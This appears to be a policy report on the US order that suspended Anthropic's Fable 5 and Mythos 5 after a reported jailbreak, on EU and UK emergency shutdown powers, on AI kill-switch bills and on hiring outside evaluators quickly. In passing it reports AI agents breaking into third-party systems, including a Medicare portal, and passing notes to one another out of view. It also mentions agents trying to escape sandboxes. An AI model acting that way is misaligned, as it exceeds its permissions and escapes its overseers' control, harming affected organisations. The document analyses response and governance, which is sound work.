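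Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check who was foreign, a problem that Fortune (2026) also reported. A company can withdraw a service from Italy alone because a visitor's internet address usually shows which country they are in, but the address doesn't show their nationality. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have built nationality checks for at least some business customers. But the order took effect at once, so the company had to choose between breaking the law and switching the models off for everyone.

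The effects spread through customers' software. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their sales platforms and coding tools for anything that called the models automatically, and warned that firms with American staff could also lose service. The controls also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a control on the model itself could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

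### Was the order lawful?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company in writing that it now needs an export licence. The department normally makes general rules by publishing a draft and inviting comments, and Rozenshtein explains that such letters avoid that delay. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the letter had also gone through no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they need not approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement.

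Commerce has sent letters of this kind fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, so the procedure was fairly ordinary. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this letter unprecedented, since earlier ones concerned dealings with specific buyers. It is harder to say whether export law covers the use of a chatbot at all.

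Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons for doubt. Commerce relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet it restricted access for foreigners of every nationality. Commerce did not explain in its letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on exports of emerging technology essential to national security, but such controls still require an export. Somebody who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In 2016 Commerce's export bureau wrote that merely having potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it.

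The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of this. The essay compares distillation to working out a program's source code from its runnable version, which a skilled engineer can do with effort. Giving the runnable version to a foreigner in the United States still doesn't count as an export under the rules. Extracting a model from its answers is also laborious, so it is hard to see why the rules should treat providing those answers more strictly.

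Rozenshtein was slightly more sympathetic to the government and found its authority at least plausible on its face. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers, such as detailed help with a cyberattack, might qualify. That would support a control on those answers, but to justify blocking every foreigner from every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work. He also pointed out that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been odd if existing law already covered it.

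No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had lost access, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case after the models came back. Its lawyer, in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

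### What the government knew

The two sides disagree about the facts behind the order. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it, and that Anthropic had refused. By his account, the company had notice and the letter was a last resort. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also said it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things.

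Anthropic later tested this more thoroughly and reported that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. If so, the shutdown removed very little danger, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could check.

Kessler denied that the order had rested on a phone call and said it followed an evaluation of the risks. When pressed on whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested Fable's original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards may still have a flaw. But the centre's reported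 view gives little reason to think that it called for a shutdown in 90 minutes.

Some officials seem to have had regrets. Sources told Axios for *They screwed us* (2026) that fast-moving technology and clashing personalities had led the government to hastily use a blunt instrument "instead of a scalpel".

The government lifted the order in stages. On 26 June it approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 was available again the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's own measurement, blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.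 Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models.

Washington got a similar result from OpenAI without an order. It asked the company to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as DW reported, and OpenAI complied under protest. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements. A request is the fastest procedure because it needs no legal basis or hearing. It is also hard to challenge because there is no order to appeal. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal", so they may feel less free to refuse the next request.

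### How the orders compare

| Product | Event | Order | Legal basis | Step skipped or shortened | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Italy) | Data breach, 20 March 2023 | 30 March 2023 | EU data protection law | Board vote and prior hearing | Company heard on 5 April, board ratified on 8 April |
| DeepSeek (Italy) | Request for information, 28 January 2025 | 30 January 2025 | EU data protection law | Full inquiry | Inquiry opened with the order |
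| Cruise (California) | Crash, 2 October 2023 | 24 October 2023 | State rules on driverless vehicles | Prior hearing | Hearing available on request |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (US) | Jailbreak report, by 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Export control law | Public comment, interagency review | Negotiation, controls lifted on 30 June |

Courts played almost no part in how the ChatGPT and Fable orders ended. Both companies accepted conditions and had their products back in service within a month. The Garante's decision of 11 April gave OpenAI 60 days to challenge it in court, about twice as long as ChatGPT was offline in Italy. A company has little reason to sue if it can resume service before a judge considers the case. This suits everyone involved, but it means a regulator could repeat a legally doubtful order many times before anyone challenged it in court.

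An early check inside the government therefore matters more than a late one in court. Stanzione needed three colleagues to agree within a month, and they heard from OpenAI before deciding, whereas no second body had to confirm Lutnick's letter.

### What the EU AI Act allows

The Italian orders rested on privacy law, which would be of little use against an agent that damages a power grid without processing personal data. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national market surveillance authority with reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must first evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the operator fails to do so, the authority can ban or restrict the system. Other member states and the Commission normally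 have three months to object.

The Act also applies the right to be heard in Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks, which gives the operator at least ten working days to respond before the authority takes a measure. If the hearing and the longest correction period run one after the other, they add 25 working days, or five weeks, to the time taken by the evaluation.

An authority may skip the prior hearing if urgency makes one impossible, as long as it hears the operator as soon as it can afterwards and promptly reviews the measure. The 15 days for correction is a maximum, so the authority can demand a correction by the next morning. Authorities will probably need the urgency exception often, because their seven-day deadline after a serious-incident report is shorter than an ordinary hearing.

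Authorities also have few rules to enforce for now, because most of the high-risk duties have been postponed. They can act mainly on the Act's outright bans and its transparency rules.

The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models such as Fable 5 or GPT-6. Article 93 lets it request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before requesting measures against a systemic risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find serious and substantiated grounds for concern. It may also open a structured dialogue with the provider first.

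Article 94 gives these providers the same right to be heard, apparently with the same urgency exception. But Article 93 contains no express power to order interim measures during an investigation, whereas the Digital Services Act gives the Commission that power over very large online platforms. Article 101 has the Commission write detailed rules for proceedings that can lead to a fine, but the threat of a later fine may not persuade a company to switch off a model immediately. On paper, an Italian privacy official could block a chatbot in Italy faster than the Commission could get a dangerous model withdrawn across Europe.

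### British powers

The United Kingdom's communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 against websites and apps. It can investigate and fine a service on its own, but it needs a court order to cut the service off. The court can order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with the service, or order internet providers and app stores to block it.

Ofcom would normally have to establish a breach first. In urgent cases, a court may make an interim order sooner if the service is likely to be breaking the rules and the risk of harm to people in the UK is too high to wait for proof. Ofcom can apply without telling the company if it explains why. Requiring a court order gives a judge the chance to refuse, which nobody had in Washington on 12 June. It need not add much delay, because judges can hear urgent applications within hours.

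This route is limited in scope because the Online Safety Act is about harmful content and the services that spread it. The Act would be poorly suited to stopping an agent that had broken into a hospital's computers, and entirely unsuited to stopping a model still in training. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, alleges a wider gap in the government's powers to intervene in an AI emergency, and Ofcom's example supports that claim.

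The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might fill part of the gap. The version the government introduced in November 2025 would bring data centres and firms that manage other organisations' computer systems under cybersecurity regulation, and ministers could direct regulated organisations to act when national security is at risk. The bill does not regulate AI developers as a separate category. A minister could perhaps order a British data centre to cut off a model, but such an order would do little about a model running in Texas.

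### Proposals for new emergency powers

No US law directly specifies who may order a company to halt an AI system. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of the seven fully covered coordination, preserving evidence and the conditions for restarting. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for sharing new models with the government but expressly did not authorise compulsory approval of them.

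Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department could also order a slowdown, and would consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials before issuing either order. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the technical ability to obey. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. In late November the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

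The bill would not have covered either of the summer's big cases. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to other people, and the Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Fable 5 was three days old when the government stopped it, so it had earned nothing the year before. Unless the final text counts earlier versions of a product, the emergency power would not cover the newest and most capable models in their first months, when people know least about them.

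UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* summarises a different proposal, which California's government published on 16 November. State officials could halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would stay in force while a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work and cancel the order once the danger had passed. The proposal has no force until the legislature acts on it. A separate proposed ballot initiative would create a commission that could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office.

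The facts Anthropic described in June would probably fail California's test, because a jailbreak that reveals minor, already known vulnerabilities falls far short of compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The facts as Sacks described them, with the jailbreak producing a working cyber weapon, could pass. A strict legal test would have required officials to state their allegations, though it would not have settled whose account was right.

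Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticize such plans for leaving unclear who orders a shutdown, what it covers and when it is justified. What to shut off may be the hardest question. A regulator can order a developer to stop serving a model, but an agent may also hold stolen credentials or be running on somebody else's machines. Perez therefore wants an emergency power to order a stop at the infrastructure level, including at cloud providers.

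### Act first or hear first?

American courts have long accepted that the government may act in an emergency before holding a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy poultry that inspectors considered rotten without waiting for one, because people might eat the poultry in the meantime and the owner could sue afterwards.

In a simple model, let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm per day that a shutdown would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm per day to people who lose the service. If a hearing takes *d* days, waiting for it causes *p* × *H* × *d* of harm on average, and shutting the system down in the meantime causes *C* × *d*. Shutting it down before the hearing is better if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*.

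Suppose that losing a model costs its users $10 million a day and that the feared attacks would do $100 million of damage a day. Officials should then act first if they think the danger is more than 10 per cent likely to be real. The length of the hearing cancels out, so a slow hearing is no reason by itself to skip it. It does make either mistake more expensive. (If the harm grows from day to day, as it might with a spreading agent, a longer hearing does favour acting first.)

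*H* counts only harm that the shutdown would prevent. The DMV's suspension did well on this measure because a suspended taxi can't drag anyone. If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers could get the same help from half a dozen other models, so *H* for Commerce's order was close to zero, and even complete certainty about the jailbreak would not have justified it.

A very short hearing could have brought this out. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic was already claiming that GPT-5.5 could do what Fable had done, and government testers could probably have checked that over the weekend. Waiting until Monday would have carried some risk, but there was no public sign that attackers were using the technique. Even a weekend is too long to wait when an agent is in the middle of breaking into other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents were in July.

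Perez offers some evidence that regulators and companies stop AI systems too rarely rather than too often. He had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and they found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of them. But a collection of harmful incidents will contain few mistaken shutdowns, so it can't be used to estimate how common those are. Perez also looked at what was missing in cases where a stop had been possible. It was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical ability to stop the system for physical harms and agents. An emergency order can't supply that technical ability during an incident.

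## Does competitive tendering delay the outside help governments need?

After a government orders a company to switch off a model, someone still has to find out what the model did and whether a repaired version is safe. A government without enough specialists has to hire outside ones. A full tender for this work can take half a year, while an order under an arrangement made in advance can take less than two weeks.

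The dated purchases behind those figures were all routine. No source cited here shows a tender delaying the response to an AI incident in progress, so the claim that tendering causes such delays is an inference from ordinary purchasing. The 2026 incidents don't settle the question, because OpenAI investigated its own agents and Services Australia's staff confirmed the flaw in the Medicare portal themselves.

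### What a government might have to buy

Governments already hire forensic investigators after ordinary computer break-ins to reconstruct what happened from logs and damaged machines. Model evaluators, who test what a model can and will do, are scarcer. They might test, for example, whether a retrained agent still tries to escape its sandbox. Both groups need computing power, which a government can often get by ordering more from a cloud provider it already uses.

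Governments may also need secure access to the model. Normally only the developer can provide this, so a tender for access would be pointless, and tendering matters mainly for hiring people. Governments mostly rely on voluntary agreements for access, although Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

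### How long purchases have taken

In 2025 the EU's AI Office sought contractors to help it assess the risks of general-purpose models. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divided the work into six lots:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
2. offensive hacking
3. loss of control
4. harmful manipulation
5. sociotechnical risks
6. software, cloud support and methods for testing agents.

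The tender had a budget of €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. It was open by 17 July 2025, and bids were due on 25 August, as BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reported. The first winner to announce its role was FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, which said on 2 February 2026 that it would lead the consortium for Lot 1 and work on Lot 4 as a subcontractor (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026)). Four days later, the consultancy Technopolis Group announced its work on sociotechnical risks, the subject of Lot 5 (*AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026)).

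FAR.AI's announcement came 161 days after bids closed and at least 200 days after the tender opened. The Commission may have chosen the winners some weeks before the announcement, so the actual wait could be shorter. The wait probably did little harm, since the Commission couldn't fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. But if a serious incident had happened in October 2025, the AI Office would have received bids but not yet hired a contractor.

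Britain has been quicker. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) buys on behalf of the UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025). It often invites bids from suppliers on a "dynamic purchasing system", a list they can join at any time if they meet basic conditions. In one such purchase, for safety testing and research, bids closed on 9 October 2024 and the contract started 12 days later (DSIT, 2025). In another, for ways of monitoring AI risks to critical infrastructure, DSIT took two weeks to pick a winner, and the contract was running after a month that included Christmas (DSIT, 2026).

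These jobs can attract real competition. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids for a £5 million contract, which Rethink Priorities UK won. The official form still classes the contract as awarded without a published call for competition, because DSIT ordered through the list. Counting direct awards from these forms alone would therefore give too high a total.

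| Purchase | Route | Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU risk assessment, six lots | Tender | Bids close | First winner's announcement | 161 |
| UK safeguards research, 2024 | Not stated | Bids close | Contract starts | 56 |
| UK testing and research, 2024 | Pre-vetted list | Bids close | Contract starts | 12 |
| UK infrastructure risks, 2025 | Pre-vetted list | Bids close | Contract starts | 31 |
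| UK-backed AI safety report, 2025 | Direct award | First notice | Earliest possible signing | 40 |

The safeguards figure comes from DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024). The times are counted from different starting points, so small differences between rows mean little. Most rows leave out the time suppliers spent writing bids, and none includes the time officials spent working out what they wanted.

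That preparation can take a long time. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, interviewed officials about buying AI. Senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that contracts under the ordinary federal rules can take two years to award. They blamed market research requirements and an approval process that can take up to a year by itself.

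These are officials' estimates, and GAO did not time the purchases. Its 13 in-depth cases are too few to represent the whole government, and they concern AI products and services, not help during an incident. Still, officials at all five agencies GAO examined said traditional purchasing was poorly suited to the speed of AI development.

All five agencies were also short of technical experts to define requirements and judge proposals, a problem that a tender waiver wouldn't solve. Officials working on a network-monitoring purchase at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said the shortage had delayed purchasing tasks. An agency that can't describe what it needs will struggle to buy it by any route, and a direct award makes the problem worse in one respect, because the agency has no rival bids to learn from.

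### Skipping the competition

Britain's institute and its predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, have also bought expertise without competition. On 18 September 2023 the taskforce awarded Trail of Bits, an American security firm, a £406,100 contract to develop tests of AI models' hacking abilities. Work started the same day (Contracts Finder, 2023), and the contract lasted six weeks. The DSIT order form describes it as a direct award under an existing framework, and DSIT cited the firm's "unique capability".

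In January 2024 the institute paid FutureHouse £235,084 for biological evaluations because, according to DSIT (2024), technical reasons meant nobody else could supply them. Find a Tender, a government notice service, gives the same reason for a second award to Trail of Bits. In October 2025 DSIT (2025) again cited technical reasons when it hired SaferAI for about £64,000 to review the institute's risk assessment methods.

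Those three awards show that officials could hire a specialist without a tender when they believed no one else could do the work, though none of the awards relied on urgency, which is a separate legal ground with its own tests. The officials' belief was plausible in early 2024, when very few organisations had built such evaluations. By July 2025, 18 suppliers wanted the contract that Rethink Priorities won. That contract was for different work, so the number doesn't disprove the earlier claims, but a claim that only one firm can do a job may go out of date within a year or two.

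A direct award isn't always fast, either. DSIT chose Mila, a Canadian research institute, to help produce the International AI Safety Report without a tender. It announced the plan in *International Resource* (2025) on 23 April and published its award notice (2025) on 19 May. It then had to observe a standstill, a pause in which other suppliers can object, and could sign no earlier than 2 June, 40 days after the announcement. The competitive purchase of October 2024 took less than a third of that time, counted from the closing of bids.

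DSIT moved faster in June 2026, when it gave Avella Security a short contract to continue security support at the institute. DSIT (2026) cited a need for "immediate continuity". The contract details were published 20 days after the first notice, but the parties may have signed before publication.

Congress has given some American agencies a different shortcut, "other transaction agreements", which fall largely outside the federal purchasing rules. In July 2025 the Defense Department made such agreements, each worth up to $200 million, with four leading AI companies. GAO warns that these agreements can reduce accountability and transparency. An agency without this power has to use the ordinary rules and their exceptions, or place an order under an existing contract.

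### Competing before the emergency

An advance contract is one that the buyer puts out to tender and signs before an emergency. The buyer still compares suppliers, but during the incident it only has to place an order.

Governments arrange outside help in advance in several ways. A framework agreement fixes terms with one or more suppliers, and the buyer then orders from them directly or holds a short competition among them. Under DSIT's dynamic purchasing system, buyers settle the price and choose the supplier for each job. Under a draw-down contract, the buyer has already chosen the supplier and orders work as needed. DSIT's *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute* (2024) covers penetration testing, in which hired hackers look for weaknesses in the institute's own systems.

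US agencies can order from the Federal Supply Schedule, a set of catalogues listing preapproved vendors and their established prices. GAO describes this as simpler than awarding a new contract, but it helps in an incident only if the catalogues list the specialists the agency needs.

The AI Office's slow tender has produced an arrangement of this kind. Its contractors must provide complex evaluations "on demand", including red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and brief the Commission on new incidents. FAR.AI expects its part to last three years. If a model appears to help people make biological weapons in that time, the AI Office can ask an existing contractor to test it instead of taking another 161 days to choose one. The lots cover evaluating models, not forensic work on somebody else's network, so they would not cover investigating an agent that breaks into a ministry's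 servers.

DSIT's plans had a similar gap. Its *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (January 2025) invited suppliers to discuss a possible three-year framework worth £19.5 million. The framework would have covered evaluations and research on subjects including chemistry, hacking, persuasion and autonomous systems, but DSIT didn't list incident forensics. DSIT may have had another way to get those services, but a research framework wouldn't necessarily cover emergency work.

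### FEMA's advance contracts

The United States has tried advance contracting on a much larger scale. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had to arrange housing and supplies quickly, often without full competition. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006 required the agency to identify recurring disaster needs it could contract for in advance, and to set up those contracts where practical and cost-effective.

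Federal agencies used advance contracts heavily in 2017, when Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria and the California wildfires struck within a few months. *2017 Disaster Contracting* (GAO, 2018) reports that FEMA and the Army Corps of Engineers had committed about $4.5 billion through these contracts by the end of May 2018. That is good evidence that buyers will use advance contracts in an emergency, but it doesn't show how many days the contracts saved.

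The auditors also found that FEMA's strategy for advance contracts was out of date and that its guidance on using them during a disaster was unclear. Contracting officers could therefore have a suitable contract and still not know whether to use it. An AI agency could easily have the same problem, because an engineer who needs a forensic team at midnight may never have heard of the framework contract that the purchasing department signed two years earlier.

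FEMA's needs are also easier to forecast. Every big hurricane leaves people without roofs, power or food, so the agency can predict much of what it will have to buy even when it can't predict the storm. AI incidents are newer and more varied. In early 2026, few officials would have thought to line up experts in advance on agents that pass notes to one another through a software server.

FEMA staff who wanted a generative AI tool to help communities plan for disasters told GAO that they couldn't meet key deadlines by awarding a new contract. They used an existing contract, which was quicker but limited the terms they could add, so they couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the award. An agency that used an existing contract in an AI incident could have the same problem. It might be able to hire people quickly but have no right to see their raw test results or share them with another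 government.

### Retainers

Private companies seldom have to run tenders, yet many keep a cybersecurity firm on retainer. They do so because a good firm may be busy, especially when one attack hits many companies at once, and because lawyers can take days to agree on confidentiality and liability. Under a typical retainer, the client settles those terms in advance and may pay for a promised response time. Some retainers have no standing fee but promise less.

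A place on a framework agreement allows a supplier to work for the government but doesn't oblige it to keep staff free. If an agency wants three evaluators at work within a day, it probably has to pay for their availability as well as put the contract out to tender.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a retainer costs £200,000 a year, has a one in ten chance of being needed each year, and saves 25 days when it is. On average it saves 2.5 days a year, at £80,000 a day. It is worth buying if a day's delay would do more than £80,000 of harm, which is easily the case for a system that pays benefits to millions of people. As in the earlier restart example, though, getting help 25 days sooner may make no difference if a regulator's approval takes longer. An agency can reduce the waste by using idle hours for drills or routine testing.

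Developers can make similar arrangements. The voluntary practices that the US agencies published in October include preparing by using independent external auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. An auditor who already knows the company's systems could start work sooner than one who is new to them.

### What contracts should require of AI vendors

Some of the help a government needs will come from companies it already pays. The model's developer, a cloud provider and a reseller may each hold different logs, and any of them may control the repair. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop said purchasing channels can limit access to information during an incident. If a ministry bought its chatbot from a reseller, it may have no contract with the developer and no right to demand the developer's records.

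Besides the clauses on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities, the participants wanted audit rights, commitments to provide evidence and clear channels of communication. These are untested recommendations from a workshop of more than 400 people. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work.

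Contract clauses that require vendors to release their logs quickly would probably save more time than a faster tender in many incidents. An investigator hired within an hour can do little if the vendor takes three weeks to hand over its logs. A clause requiring the vendor to preserve logs from the first alert also protects evidence that might otherwise disappear before anyone is hired.

GAO's interviews suggest that agencies often forget such terms when they buy in a hurry. Officials working on Maven, a military system for analysing satellite and aerial images, said the Defense Department first funded it without well-defined requirements in order to get new capabilities quickly. They then couldn't hold vendors to weekly deliverables. FEMA staff couldn't share the output of an AI tool for assessing storm damage with state and federal partners because they hadn't obtained the necessary data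 rights.

Standard clauses would help, but GAO studied four agencies' purchases in depth and found that none was systematically recording what it had learned. GAO recommended that they start, and all four agreed. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* describes a proposed Defense Department programme that would give contractors' staff a way to report certain AI incidents.

### Too few independent evaluators

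Advance contracts don't increase the number of specialists. SecureBio (2026), a member of the EU's Lot 1 consortium, had already won a contract for biological threat evaluations from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which NIST, NSA and CISA now call the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. SaferAI belongs to the same European consortium and reviewed the British institute's methods. If a model released worldwide caused a biological scare, the US, the EU and the UK could all call on the same few people in the same week, though each might believe it had secured its own help.

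These overlaps have advantages, because an evaluator who has worked for two governments brings experience and can spread good methods. But a government that buys emergency capacity should ask how many other clients have a claim on the same staff, and which clients get priority.

Independence from developers is harder to secure. Evaluators often need access that only a developer can give, and some may want paid work from the companies they examine. A firm that writes a damning report could lose both. The government can require bidders to disclose such ties and exclude those with a direct conflict, and officials have far more time to check the answers during a tender than during an incident. If only one or two firms pass the check, the government may do better to hire some evaluators as permanent staff.

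## When may a government buy without a tender?

An agency that has no advance contract, or whose contractors are all busy, has to find investigators after the incident has begun. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia all allow it to hire them without a tender in an emergency, and in each the agency could have a signed contract within two days. Their rules differ most on emergencies the agency could have foreseen, and this difference will matter more as incidents involving AI agents become common.

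In a hypothetical case, a government benefits agency finds at 9 am on a Monday that an AI agent has entered its claims database and may still hold working credentials. Nobody at the agency knows who runs the agent. The agency needs an outside forensic team by 9 am on Wednesday and expects the work to take six weeks and cost $600,000, or a similar sum in local currency.

### The American urgency test

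The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) normally requires US federal agencies to buy through "full and open competition". An agency may limit the number of firms it approaches if its need is of such "unusual and compelling urgency" that the government "would be seriously injured, financially or otherwise" without that limit. Schwabe's *Redline 48 CFR FAR Part 6* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and rewritten rules, shows that the rewrite moved this test from section 6.302-2 to section 6.103-2 almost word for word.

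The exception comes with conditions:

- The contracting officer, the official who can sign for the government, must seek offers from as many firms as is practicable.
- She must justify the award in writing, including how much harm the government would otherwise suffer. She may do this after the award if writing it first would cause unreasonable delay.
- A contract above the threshold for simplified purchases may last only as long as the urgent work and the arrangement of a competitive replacement require. It may not exceed one year unless the head of the agency finds exceptional circumstances.
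- The agency must publish the justification within 30 days of the award, compared with 14 days for most other awards without full competition. It need not publish if doing so would create a security risk.

An agency also can't justify skipping competition by pointing to its own lack of advance planning.

The numbering of these rules depends on the version cited, because the government is still rewriting the FAR. The codified version, *Part 6* (2026), still had the old structure in March 2026. Agencies use the new text through "class deviations", which are standing instructions to depart from the codified rules. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 6* told its contracting officers to switch to the new text on 1 February 2026. Virtually all federal agencies have adopted similar deviations, according to the law firm Wiley's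 *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, proposed a permanent version of the new Part 6 in June 2026. By September it had begun eight of the twelve rulemakings it needs and had given no date for final rules (Wiley, *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, 2026). A White House budget official said on 9 November that the overhaul was "in the middle of being completed" (MeriTalk, *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems*, 2026).

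In the invented case, the American agency could probably have its team by Tuesday. An official *Emergency Procurement List* sets out shortcuts that need no declaration of an emergency. The contracting officer may skip the advance public notice if waiting would harm the government. In some conditions she may ask for proposals orally, so she could phone three forensic firms on Monday afternoon and choose one that evening. She could then sign a letter contract, which lets work begin before the parties have settled all the terms. In *Federal Procurement*, a report for the US Congress, Fiorentino (2023) warns that contractors on such terms have little incentive to control costs, because the government normally reimburses all their allowable costs.

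Getting the justification approved wouldn't delay her either. Under the June 2025 text, her own certification is enough for a contract of up to $750,000, so she could approve her own justification for skipping competition on a $600,000 contract. The 2026 proposal would set the limit at $900,000 for most agencies and $10 million for the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard.

A rival company could protest to GAO, which also decides disputes over federal contracts. If it does so within ten days of the award, the agency must normally suspend the work. But as Fiorentino explains, the head of the contracting activity (the office responsible for the purchase) can let the work continue by finding in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances don't permit waiting for GAO's decision.

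The FAR's separate "public interest" exception would be too slow for incident response, because the head of the agency must invoke it personally and notify Congress at least 30 days before the award.

### Does an uninstructed agent commit an "attack"?

American agencies can also use a special emergency purchasing authority to respond to cyber attacks. Congress extended the authority to cover these attacks in a defence law for the 2017 fiscal year, and the Department of Defense's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2019) announced the rule that put the change into effect. The Department of Energy's *RFO Part 18 Model Deviation Text* (2025) reproduces the rewritten version in section 18.001, which the FAR Council proposes to move to Subpart 26.2.

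The authority raises two spending thresholds for purchases that help "defend against or recover from" a cyber attack against the United States. The usual limit for purchases under simplified procedures has been $350,000 since October 2025. The authority raises it to $1 million for contracts inside the United States and $2 million for those outside. It also raises the limit for micro-purchases, which usually need no competing quotes, from $15,000 to $25,000 at home and $40,000 abroad.

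The head of the agency has to determine that the purchase serves this purpose. The FAR doesn't define "attack", and the word is a poor fit for an AI agent that nobody told to attack. It suggests somebody hostile, and the same sentence lists cyber attacks with nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological ones. "Against the United States" also suggests that somebody chose the target, but nobody had told OpenAI's agent to break into the Medicare portal.

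There is also a reasonable case for treating an AI agent's intrusion as an attack even if nobody ordered it. Security engineers often call an attempt to defeat a system's defences an attack, whatever the motive, and some of OpenAI's agents described what they were doing to a third party as an attack. The authority exists to help the government defend itself and recover, and a stolen password is just as dangerous whether a criminal or a badly supervised agent took it. An agency that has just found an intruder also can't know who, if anyone, ordered the intrusion.

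An agency head could probably defend the finding on Monday, when a criminal might well be behind the intrusion. It would be harder to defend for new purchases once a developer had shown that nobody directed the agent. The American definition of a control incident has the opposite gap. It covers an agent that nobody steers, which may not count as an attack, but excludes one steered by a criminal, which clearly does. Congress could fix this by adding serious AI incidents to the list.

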